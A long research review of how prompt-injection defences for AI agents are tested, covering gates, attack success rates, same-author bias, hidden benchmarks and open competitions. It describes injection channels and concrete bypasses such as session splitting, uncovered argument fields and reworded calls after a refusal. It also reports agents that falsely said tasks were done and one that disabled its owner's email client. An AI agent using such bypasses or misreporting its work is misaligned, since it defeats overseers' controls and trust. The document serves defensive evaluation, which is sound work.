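| Agent program | Model refused (A) | Model stopped partway or software blocked (B and C) | Attack succeeded (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

Models refused less often on OpenClaw than on Claude Code, yet attacks on OpenClaw succeeded about half as often. With the model Kimi K2.7 Code, one version of the attack succeeded in all 20 runs on Claude Code and in none on OpenClaw, even though the model never refused outright there. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude Code, which has no built-in support for messages from other agents and so adds no warning to them.

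A language-model agent sorted each run into a class twice. The two results matched for 806 of the 900 runs, and a person decided the other 94. On a sample of 90 runs, the agent's labels matched human labels about 94% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between B and C, which determines whether the model or the software gets the credit, is not strictly defined. The shares for A and D are more reliable than those for B and C.

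### A refusal that depended on a label

The gateway's records suggest that Hermes did best because it adds a label warning that the sender is untrusted before the model reads a message from another agent. OpenClaw's label only identifies where the message came from. The paper tested the effect of such warnings on three channels, with 20 runs per condition, using Hermes with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

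| Where the attack came in | ASR without warning | ASR with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Message from another agent | 60% | 0% |
| Description of a malicious tool already installed | 95% | 0% |
| Memory left over from an earlier successful attack | 35% | 0% |

All 60 runs with a warning fall in class A, which attributes the defence to the model. But without the warning, 12, 19 and 7 of 20 attacks succeeded against the same model, so the warning label was partly responsible. Class A identifies the layer that made the last decision, but not what that decision depended on. The paper therefore treats the labelling of incoming content as a separate layer.

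This test case was chosen because the agent programs had differed so much on it, so the average effect of such labels is probably smaller. The attacker followed a fixed procedure and never tried to get around the labels. In the first test, the replacement label dropped the warning and also described the message as routine, so part of the 60% may come from that reassurance.

### Two stacks at zero

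Yin's two stacks both reached an ASR of zero, but in different ways. In the first, a confirmation gate allows a risky call only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and the argument checks include a list of permitted recipients. The second relies on a keyword filter and a warning in the system prompt. Yin also tested each layer alone, with 360 attacked runs and 20 ordinary tasks per configuration. The agent ran on a DeepSeek chat model.

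| Defence | Model proposed the harmful call | ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 33.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | 49.7% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Argument checks | 49.4% | 6.7% | 20 of 20 |
| Gate and argument checks | 49.7% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Warning | 21.9% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | 49.2% | 20.0% | 20 of 20 |
| Warning and keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% | 0 of 20 |

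The confirmation gate alone accounts for the first stack's zero. Yin argues that the argument checks are still useful because they limit what an action may touch, while the gate controls whether it may happen at all. In this suite, however, the checks stopped nothing that the gate had missed. In the second stack, the warning alone produced the zero, but it also caused every ordinary task to fail.

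With the first stack, the model proposed the harmful call in about 179 of the 360 runs, and the stack blocked it every time. Without any defence, only 120 runs did damage, so the number of blocks again overstates the harm prevented. With the second stack, the model proposed the harmful call in only about 84 runs, and most of those calls were useless because the model named the tool but left the arguments empty. An evaluator who counted only blocks and refusals could not have classified these useless calls.

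Yin also tested each layer alone in 30 scenarios, letting an attacker rewrite its text for seven rounds. By the end, the keyword filter had failed in 83% of scenarios and the argument checks in 30%. The gate and the warning still had no failures, although the attacker had got the model to propose the harmful call in 83% of scenarios with the gate and 37% with the warning.

### Whether the first zero is a guarantee

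Yin concludes that the first zero is structural, because the model can't write the record that the gate checks, and that the second is luck, because it depends on how one model reacts to a warning. The first claim is well supported within the test bed, where the gate refused the harmful calls however often the model proposed them. The result was the same with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

"Luck" is harder to establish, because the second stack never failed on the test bed either. It let no attacks through with Llama 3.1 8B or against an attacker who knew the system prompt and the keyword list. Yin predicts that a strong enough attack would break it. Other tests provide some evidence for this, since the stack let through one of 16 attacks from the JADE benchmark and a few on AgentDojo. The complete loss of ordinary tasks may also be specific to the test bed, because it didn't recur on AgentDojo.

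The first zero would be a guarantee only if the gate had a working rule for every harmful call, only the platform could write confirmations, and the user confirmed only what they wanted.

The first condition failed when Yin moved the stack to AgentDojo. The gate classed password changes as risky, but its rule checked for a recipient, and a password change has none, so the calls went through. Yin reports this and describes password changes as outside the gate's domain, but a buyer who saw them on the list of risky actions would reasonably have assumed they were covered. If a designer can redefine the domain after a breach, the ASR inside it will always be zero, so the covered calls need to be listed before the test. In three of AgentDojo's four environments, the stack was not significantly better than no defence.

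The second condition concerns the record. Yin cites another defence that relies on recorded confirmations. The ASR against it was zero when the records were intact and 8.8% when an attacker had forged 10% of the confirmations. The third condition is the weakest for the payments assistant. A clerk who trusts the altered invoice will confirm the payment, which creates a genuine record of the clerk's agreement but doesn't prove that the account belongs to the supplier.

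The zero is best understood as a conditional guarantee. It is useful because a company can check the conditions by reading the gate's rules and approval procedure, whereas it has no comparable way to check how a model will react to a warning next year. But Yin built the scenarios, the defences and the sandbox, and wrote eight of the twelve attack variants, so the tests were unlikely to include a call that Yin had overlooked.

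### Sending harmful calls straight to the gate

If the model refuses nearly every attack in a test, the evaluator learns almost nothing about the gate behind it. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, had this problem when testing a gate called Shield. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack with Shield on or off, so Shield made no difference to the ASR. The attacks were probably rather weak, given that a quarter of Yin's attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B when it had no defence. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, did comply with harmful requests in a brief manual trial.

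Fokou's solution is assume-compromise testing. The test program leaves out the model and sends harmful tool calls directly to the gate, as a completely hijacked model might. Shield examines each call in up to four successive stages: fixed rules, pattern rules combined with a trained classifier, a language model given only the call, and a person, whom the test program simulates.

| Setting | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
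|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Strict | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

The default setting skips the classifier for seven kinds of action that tended to trigger false alarms. The three harmful calls that got through were all ambiguous, and the language model rated them acceptable. Because this model lacks context, it is hard to manipulate but cannot determine whether the user wanted the action.

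The main advantage of this kind of test is that its result doesn't depend on the model behaving well. A gate that refuses a call whatever prompted it will still refuse that call if an attacker finds a new injection technique or the operator switches to a cheaper model. The test is also quick to run and shows which rules are missing. Fokou found several gaps this way and added 17 pattern rules and bans on access to certain files before the final run, so the 98.9% block rate partly reflects repairs made in response to the tests.

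The result is not an ASR for the agent. If a model proposes the harmful call in a share r of attacks, and the gate allows a share m of those calls, then without retries or other layers

ASR = r × m.

Assume-compromise testing sets r to 1 and estimates m. Fokou's ASR of 100% without Shield is therefore an assumption, not a finding. Some of the 280 calls are labelled "indirect injection", but no model read any injected text, so they can't show whether such an injection would work.

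The estimate of m depends on which calls the evaluator chooses. An evaluator could send the payments gate 280 transfers to unknown accounts and see it block them all, yet an attacker who had got an account onto the supplier list would still succeed every time. Similarly, Shield checks the command that runs a script but not what the script contains. A hijacked model could write a harmful program in one call and run it in another, and each call might look ordinary.

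A real model also reacts to being refused. The simulated attacker in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* is a harder test in this respect because it follows every injected instruction, tries every variant of every attack in its library and floods the approver with requests. A separate program then checks each executed action against what the user's request authorised, independently of the defence.

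A test that starts at the gate cannot measure other parts of the agent's behaviour. For example, the assistant could persuade an employee to make the bank transfer by hand, a kind of harm that Fokou explicitly excludes. The 50 legitimate calls can show false alarms, but not whether the agent would recover from one and finish its task.

Evaluators can make the calls more realistic by recording ones that a model actually proposed. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses paired replay, which submits the same recorded request under different permission policies. Because the request is identical each time, any difference in outcome must come from the policy. This shows what would have happened without the layer, but only for that request. The evaluator has to let the agent keep running to find out whether the model would have tried another route after being blocked.

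## When the builders of the defence write the attacks

In a same-author evaluation, the team that built the defence also wrote the attacks. This is common in research on agents. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined six published defences for that protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. They report that each team had tested its defence on data it created itself. Even if the builders are honest and careful, the attack success rate may be much lower than it would be for someone else's attacks.

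### The argument

Suppose the payments company's engineers think of prompt injection as instructions in hidden text. They build a filter to find such instructions and test it on 200 invoices that contain them. Two attacks succeed, so the ASR is 1%. A month later, a fraudster who has broken into a supplier's email account sends an ordinary-looking invoice with the wrong account number printed on it. The filter passes it because it contains no hidden text and no instructions. The 1% ASR did not reflect this weakness because none of the 200 test invoices was like this one.

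In general terms:

1. Builders design a defence against the attacks they expect.
2. They draw on the same expectations when they write attacks to test it.
3. The attacks they did not expect are therefore mostly missing from the suite.
4. An ASR describes only the attacks in the suite.

A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that the defence will stop attacks its builders didn't expect. The gaps in the suite are worse than ordinary sampling gaps, because the attacks missing from it are also the ones the builders did least to stop.

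Premise 2 is the most open to doubt. Builders can borrow attacks from other people, as Yin did for four of the twelve attack variants, or run a search program that finds attacks they never imagined. But they still choose the attacker's goals, the places where hostile text can enter and the check for success, so their expectations can still shape the test.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) presents a gate that checks each tool call against six conditions. One condition forbids dangerous combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. Muruaga designed 23 adaptive attacks to cover all six conditions, and every one turned out as predicted. Some attacks had several variants. The gate blocked 23 of the 24 variants that aimed at a forbidden outcome. The remaining variant split its steps between two sessions, which the design does not claim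 to stop.

A test suite organised around the gate's six conditions is good for finding a condition that the software fails to enforce, but it is much less likely to reveal that the gate needs a seventh. Muruaga also ran InjecAgent, a benchmark written by other people. It includes 510 cases of direct harm, such as an unauthorised action that needs no earlier step, and 60.4% of these got past the gate. Muruaga regards those attacks as outside what the gate was designed to stop and leaves them to other defences, but a reader who saw only Muruaga's own attacks would have expected about one failure in 24.

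Muruaga discloses that the adaptive attacks were "self-designed rather than externally red-teamed". Yin also lists the self-built test bed among the study's limitations. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a defence that screens the plans of AI agents that design genetic sequences. It reports that no independent team has attacked the defence, and that in part of the tests one program generated both the attacks and the harmless comparison cases.

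*PARSE* (2026) presents a defence that rewrites documents before an agent uses them. It names two weak points that follow from the defence's design but tests neither. Because this admission is specific, it shows outsiders where to start testing as well as warning readers to be careful.

### Schneier's remark

Cryptographers met this problem long before AI agents existed. In a 1998 essay for amateur cipher designers, Bruce Schneier wrote that anyone, from a beginner to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that they cannot break themselves. He recalls the remark in *Schneier's Law*, and in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) he called the essay still relevant. The writer Cory Doctorow named the remark Schneier's law in 2004, but the idea is older. Charles Babbage observed in 1864 that everyone even slightly acquainted with deciphering is convinced they can construct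 a cipher nobody else can solve.

Schneier applies the remark to security systems in general. He says designers are usually right that they cannot break their own system, but wrong to offer this as evidence that nobody can.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence is sound when the same attacker would usually have beaten a weak one. As an invented example, suppose half of all new defences are weak, and the builders' own attacks fail against every sound defence and nine in ten weak ones. If their attacks fail against a new defence, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to only about 53%. If the attacks would have failed against only one in ten weak defences, the chance rises to about 91%.

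Four problems can make a weak defence look strong when its builders also write the attacks: shared blind spots, tuning on the test cases, stopping the search for attacks early, and weak baselines or graders. They leave different traces, so an outsider can check for each one separately.

### Shared blind spots

Neither the filter nor the test suite covered attacks that contain no instruction, such as the invoice with the printed account number. An outsider can look for such gaps by asking people who have not seen the defence to write attacks, then checking whether the successful ones belong to any family in the builders' suite. If most do not, the builders considered too narrow a range of attacks.

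*AgentRedBench* (2026) trains a guard model on attacks written by two Claude models and tests it on attacks written by a GPT model and a Gemini model. This can show whether the guard has learned only one developer's style of attack, but it can't reveal a kind of scenario that the team left out for all four models.

Another check is to run the defence on a test bed that somebody else built. The stack that combines a confirmation gate with checks on arguments had stopped every attack on Yin's own test bed. Yin then tested it on AgentDojo, running every pair of user task and attacker goal with four styles of attack.

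| Environment | Runs per defence | ASR, no defence | ASR, Yin's stack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Yin's stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 576 | 4.3% | 0.5% | 86.6% | 79.7% |
| Travel | 560 | 4.6% | 4.1% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| Workspace | 960 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| Slack | 420 | 7.9% | 8.8% | 82.6% | 74.8% |

In banking, the number of successful attacks fell from 25 to three, and the remaining three were all password changes, which the gate's rule did not cover. In the other three environments combined, the number rose from 62 to 64. Yin ran each case only once, and *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites a finding that up to 35% of single-run labels on AgentDojo change on a rerun. The small differences are therefore not meaningful, and the stack gave clear protection only in banking.

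The loss of protection on AgentDojo happened because Yin's own attack suite was narrow, not because its attacks were weak. Without a defence, they succeeded in a third of runs, far more often than AgentDojo's attacks did against the same model. The move to AgentDojo exposed two things that Yin's suite had left out.

One problem was that the gate looked for the recipient of an action only in fields called "recipient", "to", "account", "target" or "email". AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the gate never compared an email address with its list of permitted ones. Yin reports that none of the published attack success rates depends on this gap. It could easily have gone unnoticed on the home test bed, where the same person wrote the tools and the gate.

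The gap also inflated the original stack's benign success rate, because a check that never runs can't cause false alarms. When Yin extended the gate to cover the missing fields and some further tools in the travel environment, it blocked 29 calls. One was a genuine attack, and the other 28 were legitimate emails to the user's wife. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 72.0%.

The other omission was goals that need no tool call, which could not count as successes on Yin's home test bed. One of AgentDojo's travel goals succeeds if certain words appear in the agent's answer. It accounts for 22 of the 23 successes against the stack on AgentDojo, and no gate on tool calls could have stopped those 22.

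Even the good result in banking should be read with caution, because the gate's list contained the six account numbers that appear in AgentDojo's own banking files. A real company would also have a supplier list, but it probably wouldn't match the test data so closely. No fixed list can handle one AgentDojo task, in which the user asks to pay a new landlord whose account is the one the attacker uses in other cases. If the list includes that account, the gate lets those attacks through, and if it doesn't, the gate blocks the rent.

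### Tuning the defence on the test cases

Suppose 12 of the company's 200 test invoices get through. The engineers add a rule for each, run the same 200 again and report an ASR of zero. The new rules may be good, but the zero partly measures how well they fit those 12 invoices. Fokou's test of the Shield gate had the same weakness, because Shield's 17 pattern rules were added before the final run.

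An outsider can detect tuning by writing fresh cases after the builders have frozen the defence. The new cases should belong to the same families as the old ones, because a failure on a new family could equally come from a blind spot. If the ASR is zero on the old invoices and 10% on reworded versions of them, the defence is probably tuned to the original wording.

*ChannelGuard* (2026) reports this pattern in its own defence, which blocks messages that contain any of 20 fixed English phrases. On the open models in the test, only six phrases accounted for the blocks, and reworded attacks got past the list on every model. The result shows that the blocks depended on particular wording, though it doesn't prove that anybody picked the phrases with the test cases in mind.

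The test data can also contain clues that a real attack would lack. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own layered defence, CASCADE, and the 5,000 samples they had tested it on. In 65.6% of the samples, the text sat inside one of five fixed templates, and the template alone was enough to distinguish attacks from harmless text. On the same texts, adding a template raised the detection rate from 86.0% to 98.0% and lowered the false alarm rate from 21.2% to 3.2%. A detector could therefore improve its score without getting better at recognising attacks.

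An outsider can check for this flaw using only the published test data, without access to the defence. If a trivial program can separate the company's malicious test invoices from the harmless ones by file name or layout, a high detection rate on them proves little. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) applies a related idea to published benchmarks, changing how each one presents a threat while keeping the threat and the grading fixed. It cites an experiment in which switching the same questions from multiple choice to open answers moved safety results by 5 to 20 percentage points.

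The CASCADE audit also led to corrections. The first version of the paper had reported one rule engine's score as that of the whole system, and had ranked the system against other teams' defences without running them. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş withdrew the ranking. They also corrected a later conclusion that overlap between the test data and the detector's reference texts had not inflated the results. Builders can find such errors in their own work, though here they did not do so until the third version.

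### Stopping the search early

An engineer at the payments company tries different wordings until the assistant pays the wrong account, then fixes the weakness and starts again. After an afternoon without a successful attack, the engineer writes up the result. The builders have more work to do after each successful attack and can finish after a long enough run of failures, so the results determine how long the search lasts.

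In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) describes a client who had designed a cipher without training in cryptography. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the company broke the second version in two days and later broke the third. The fourth version survived the 40 hours allowed by the contract, and the client was happy. Schneier thought the client was in some ways worse off than before, because the cipher was no longer obviously flawed and the client now had a written analysis to show buyers.

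The attackers were outsiders, but their independence alone did not solve the problem. The contract set their budget, and each round of repairs tailored the cipher to the attacks already tried. Schneier does not reject this cycle of breaking and fixing. Most good cryptographic systems became good that way, but they went through many more rounds of it, in public.

An outsider can check whether the builders stopped an attack too early by plotting the attack success rate against the number of attempts, then continuing the same attack for, say, ten times as many attempts. If the curve was still rising when the builders stopped, as Jain and colleagues found after 15 rounds, the builders' final figure was too low.

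Yin asked two further models, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B, to play the attacker, and they either refused or rewrote the attacks into something harmless. An evaluator who doesn't read what the attacker wrote could record such runs as successful defences.

The evaluation of *PARSE* stopped early in a different way, because its builders knew of two weak points and published before testing them. First, the defence fully rewrites only documents that sound like instructions and simply paraphrases the rest. The study found no evidence that paraphrasing lowers the ASR, yet 59% of its benchmark documents were only paraphrased. Second, the defence deliberately preserves anything it has recorded as a fact.

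### Weak baselines and graders

A new gate can look good because it is compared with a weak alternative. Suppose the payments company compares its gate with a keyword filter that its own engineers wrote in an hour. The filter blocks half of all genuine invoices, so the gate wins easily, but a buyer can't learn from this comparison whether the gate beats the filters on the market.

Yin's rival stack, the warning plus the keyword filter, had failed every ordinary task on Yin's own test bed. In AgentDojo's banking environment, it completed 87.7% of tasks, eight percentage points more than the stack Yin favoured. It let through 11 attacks in 576 runs, against three for the favoured stack, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Yin describes the rival there as prompt hardening, so the keyword filter may not have been part of it. Even so, a buyer could reasonably choose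 either stack on these figures, whereas the first test would have ruled out the rival.

Muruaga compared their own gate with a home-made, simplified simulation of one competitor, SEAgent, and with the real code of another, Progent. The simulation let through 60% of one group of attacks from Agent Security Bench, and Muruaga's gate let through none. Muruaga warns that the simulation leaves out part of SEAgent's mechanism, so the real gap may be smaller. On AgentDojo, Progent and the gate both had an ASR of zero, and Progent's task completion rate was 1.6 percentage points higher. The second comparison is more convincing because it used the competitor's own code. The competitors and benchmarks also differed, so the simulation may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

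A real competitor can also be the wrong choice for comparison. *AgentRedBench* compares its guard with four open-source guard models, none of which was trained on injections that arrive in tool results. An outsider should run competitors designed for the same job, using their original code and the settings their developers recommend.

Graders need a separate check. If the company's grader counts only payments to one known criminal account, it will miss a theft that uses another. An outsider can regrade a sample without knowing which defence was on, and can give the grader some attacks known to have succeeded. In *AgentRedBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the attacks and judged them, so the team had GPT-5.4 regrade 178 attempts. In 92.1% of those attempts, the two models agreed on whether harm had occurred.

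In the worst case, the defence is never on during the test. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) reports that the labels for different defences in its test system had no effect on what ran, so the results could not support any conclusion about those defences. Comparing the logs of a protected run and an unprotected one would quickly expose this kind of fault.

### What builders can still establish

Builders have one advantage over outsiders, because they know where they made compromises. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, since they are "often in the best position" to find the weaknesses.

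In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show that builders can find weaknesses by attacking their own defence. Their gate compares the content of a tool call with material the agent has read, to catch data being sent to the wrong place. In one test, the gate refused a call, the agent rewrote the arguments, and a later request for permanent deletion went through. The abstract reports this bypass. They also kept six failed attack candidates in their totals, which avoids making the attacks look stronger than they were. They leave testing against an attacker who knows the checks to future work.

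A successful attack also counts regardless of who wrote it. If the company's own engineer gets the assistant to pay a false supplier under realistic conditions, the weakness is real. The same-author argument therefore applies to low ASRs but hardly at all to high ones. A builder who reports a 30% ASR may be underestimating the danger, but has already shown that the defence fails.

The third reply concerns proofs. Muruaga proves that if the list of forbidden pairs of actions includes, for each forbidden outcome, at least one pair that the outcome requires, then no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. Such a sequence would have to include both actions of a listed pair, and the gate would refuse the second because the first is already in the session's history. The proof assumes that the gate checks calls one at a time and that the list stays fixed during the session.

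This proof does not use an attack suite, so a narrow suite cannot weaken it. The builder's expectations still matter because they shape the list of forbidden action pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, the success rate of data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. With the complete list, four deletions still succeeded on AgentDojo because the list did not forbid deleting a file after reading one. The gate also depends on a table that assigns each tool to a type of action. On Agent Security Bench, two data-export tools got through because the table assigned them the wrong type.

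A proof thus moves the same-author problem from the attacks to the assumptions, which is a considerable improvement because other people can read the assumptions. Muruaga's lists for the four AgentDojo environments contain three to seven forbidden pairs each, plus a few longer sequences. A reviewer could go through these lists without running any attacks.

### Authorship and attack strength

The best-known evidence against builders' own tests comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 defences. They achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them, where the reported rates had been near zero. But besides being independent of the builders, they had trained attack models, a large computing budget and over 500 human contestants. With the same resources, the builders might have broken their own defences just as thoroughly.

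Outside testers do not always use stronger attacks than a defence's developers. Narisetty and colleagues, who were outsiders, tested Progent with only a single hand-written template, and their attack success rate was within the range that Progent's developers had reported. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues used a very strong attacker, GPT-Red, against their own laboratory's models. These examples are consistent with the idea that an attack's strength matters more than who wrote it, but they involve different defences and models.

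To separate the two influences, a study would have to give builders and outsiders the same defence, information, time, computing budget and grader, and repeat this for many defences. No published study appears to have done so.

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying this situation, with AI models in place of people. After each failed attack on an agent, a critic explains why it failed and a proposer writes the next attempt. Within each comparison, the same model fills every role. The experiment varies only whether the critic and the proposer work inside the target's own session, with access to everything the target saw and did, or in a separate one.

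| Critic | Proposer | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% |

Inside knowledge made the diagnosis more useful, but the target was poor at turning it into an attack on itself. Refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8%, which explains part of the drop in attack success rate (ASR). They can't explain all of it, because in one set-up the target refused only 3.6% of the time and the ASR still fell by more than 20 percentage points.

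This result suggests, but does not show, that human builders also attack their own defences half-heartedly despite knowing the weak points well. A model may hold back because of its safety training, whereas an engineer may do so because of a deadline or pride in the work. Nobody has measured how much deadlines or pride lower the attack success rate.

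## Ways to make the test independent

A company can make the test more independent by changing who writes the attacks, when it sets the rules and who sees the results. Engineers can't find their own blind spots just by trying harder. None of the six main remedies solves all four problems that arise when the same people build and test the defences: shared blind spots, tuning on the test cases, stopping the search early, and weak baselines or graders.

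| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the suite and registering predictions | Early stopping, dropped results | Blind spots |
| Attacks written by third parties | Blind spots | Tuning, if the attacks are public |
| Hidden test set | Tuning | Blind spots and grading errors of whoever keeps the set |
| Open competition | Blind spots, early stopping | The organisers' choice of goals and graders |
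| Outside team with inside access | Weak baselines and graders, faults in company procedures | Dependence on the company for access and permission to publish |
| Replication | Lucky results, coding errors | Any flaw that the replication copies |

### Freezing and registration

Registering a prediction means writing down, before the test, the expected result and how to measure it, somewhere nobody can quietly edit it. Zhang and colleagues reported the registered prediction that failed as well as those that held, which gives a reader more reason to trust the successful ones.

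Registration can also prevent early stopping. If the payments company commits to 1,000 attempts per invoice, its engineers can't stop after an afternoon without a successful attack. The company should also register the success check. The rescoring by Jain and colleagues showed that a different check can change the count of successful attacks considerably, so a builder who chose the check after the test could pick the one that gave the lower count.

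A company that wants to keep its test suite private can still prove that the suite hasn't changed by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered a single character. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and compare the two.

However, freezing a suite doesn't remove its builders' blind spots. Nor does registration reveal how many private trial runs came first.

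### Attacks from other people

A public attack suite is the easiest source of outside attacks. When Yin ran AgentDojo against a gate with a perfect record on home-made tests, the gate let password changes through. But builders can also tune a defence to a public suite, and the suite's standard attacks do not change.

Results from *AgentRedBench* suggest how much the choice of attack writer can matter. Its guard model, trained on attacks by two Claude models, detected 99.2% of their attacks on four software services left out of its training. It detected only 85.5% of attacks by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. The change of writer probably explains most of the drop, because the test with GPT and Gemini attacks included services from the guard's training, which should have made it easier. A human outsider might differ from the Claude models much more than GPT and Gemini do.

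Outsiders can also explore a system without a test suite. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers probed a group of live agents for two weeks. The agents ran on the open-source program OpenClaw and had email, chat, files and a command shell. In one of the eleven case studies, an agent that was trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client and didn't properly check whether the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

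The main strength of free exploration is that it can find failures few attack suites would include, such as an agent breaking its owner's email while trying to be discreet, and one concrete example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Exploration can't produce an attack success rate, because the researchers made no fixed number of attempts and chose which cases to describe. The agents also had very broad permissions, so a company with a strict gate may be safe from some of these failures. Exploration is most useful before the freeze, when the evaluator can still turn each discovery into a family of test cases.

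### Hidden test sets

Builders can't directly tune a defence to cases they have never seen. *AgentRedBench*, which researchers at the company StackOne released in June 2026, tests agents connected to services such as Gmail and Salesforce. The code, the descriptions of 24 services and the guard model are public, but the 215 main scenarios are secret. The researchers worry that published scenarios would end up in training data, after which a low ASR might only show that a model had memorised them.

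To get a score, a developer submits a guard or the details of a hosted agent, and the maintainers run the test themselves. They return the overall ASR, rates by type of attack and service, and measures of benign success. On request, they also return a verdict for each scenario except those in a reserve of about 20%, which changes with each major version. They never release the attack texts, the records of what the agent did or the grader's reasoning.

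A team could still learn something about the hidden cases by repeatedly submitting a guard and adjusting it after each score, especially if it received a verdict for each scenario. The published rules allow each team three named entries on the leaderboard at a time but do not limit the total number of submissions. The rotating reserve is probably the stronger protection.

Secrecy also makes the maintainers' mistakes harder to find. In an earlier version of *AgentRedBench*, 12 scenarios referred to things that did not exist in the simulation, such as a chat channel. Some agents reported that the channel was missing, while others invented a substitute, so the results partly measured how agents handle a faulty test. In the first run against the Gemini 3 Flash family, a length limit also cut off the attacking model's output 75 times. The maintainers found and fixed both faults because they could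 read the records. A developer who could not read them would be unlikely to discover that a similar fault had lowered their score.

The keeper of a hidden test may also have a stake in the results. The StackOne team wrote the scenarios and built the guard that came first in its comparison, which it trained on records from the benchmark. Competitors can't see those records, but they can generate similar ones with the public code. The guard's main test replayed attacks that had already worked on the undefended agent, so the results don't show how the guard would do against an attacker who adapted to it.

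A maintainer can still let others check some of its work without publishing the whole test. An independent auditor could read all the records in confidence, and the maintainer could publish old scenarios once they no longer count towards scores. A published hash of each version would show that nobody had changed it after seeing a competitor's result.

### The Security Arena competition

Jain and colleagues ran an open competition called Security Arena in March and April 2026. Entrants submitted 21 attacking harnesses and 20 defending ones, and the organisers added a baseline for each role. A harness is the software around a model that writes its prompts, manages the exchange and reads its output. All the harnesses used the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, so the competition measured the effect of the harness.

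Entrants practised on ten development scenarios. The organisers then scored the harnesses on 21 others, in 18,422 contests of up to ten rounds each. Every defence faced 21 attackers that somebody else had built. This reduces both tuning and blind spots, and a rival has more reason than the defence's own builder to keep looking for a weakness.

The attack success rate ranged from 5.7% against the best defence to 32.2% against the worst. It was 29.6% against the organisers' baseline and about 16% against the median entry. A better harness can therefore roughly halve the rate without any change to the model.

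The size of the spread depends heavily on how the organisers count contests in which the defender's software failed.

| Scoring rule | Successful attacks | Spread across defences |
|---|---|---|
| A software failure counts as a win for the attacker (the original rule) | 4,277 of 18,422 | 44.7 points |
| A software failure counts as a failed attack | 3,439 of 18,422 | 29.4 points |
| Contests with a software failure don't count (the main result) | 3,439 of 17,584 | 26.5 points |
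| As in the main result, with the strictest success checks | 2,328 of 17,584 | 21.0 points |

The defence with the lowest ASR had only 438 contests in the main result, while most others had over 850. Its software failed in about half of its contests. Under the original rule, the published counts imply that its ASR was about 53%, the highest in the competition. Leaving out the two defences that failed most often reduces the spread to 23.7 points, which is probably the fairest figure for comparing working defences.

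Neither first nor last place describes that defence well, because a payments assistant that crashes doesn't send money to a thief but doesn't pay suppliers either. The company should count crashes as failures to do the job and report them separately from successful attacks.

On ordinary tasks, the median team passed 96.6% of topics at the first attempt, and a team's ASR was almost uncorrelated with its success on these tasks. This suggests that the better defences did not work mainly by refusing everything. The evidence is limited because the ordinary tasks came from the development scenarios and may have involved different versions of the harnesses.

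The entrants were independent of one another, but the organisers still chose the scenarios, the attackers' goals and the success checks. These choices strongly affected the results. When Jain and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how often attacks succeeded, the ranking for the baseline defence was almost the same as for the average of the other 20 (rank correlation 0.95). A new set of scenarios might therefore change the results more than another 20 entrants would. The attacks also came from harnesses built on a single model, which limits them to what that model can and will write. A contest with human attackers, like the one Nasr and colleagues held, avoids that limit.

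### Outside teams with inside access

Testing a finished system from outside can miss problems in the procedures around it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about AI companies, and the argument also applies to the payments assistant. An outsider who can only send invoices may never learn that clerks copy new account numbers from invoices onto the supplier list.

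Two AI companies began admitting outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Their arrangements cover much more than agent defences, but any company that admits outside evaluators will have to settle the same questions about scope, publication and redaction.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR publishes its own findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over them, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

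If a developer can redact an evaluator's report, readers may not see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, even though they can't check that evidence.

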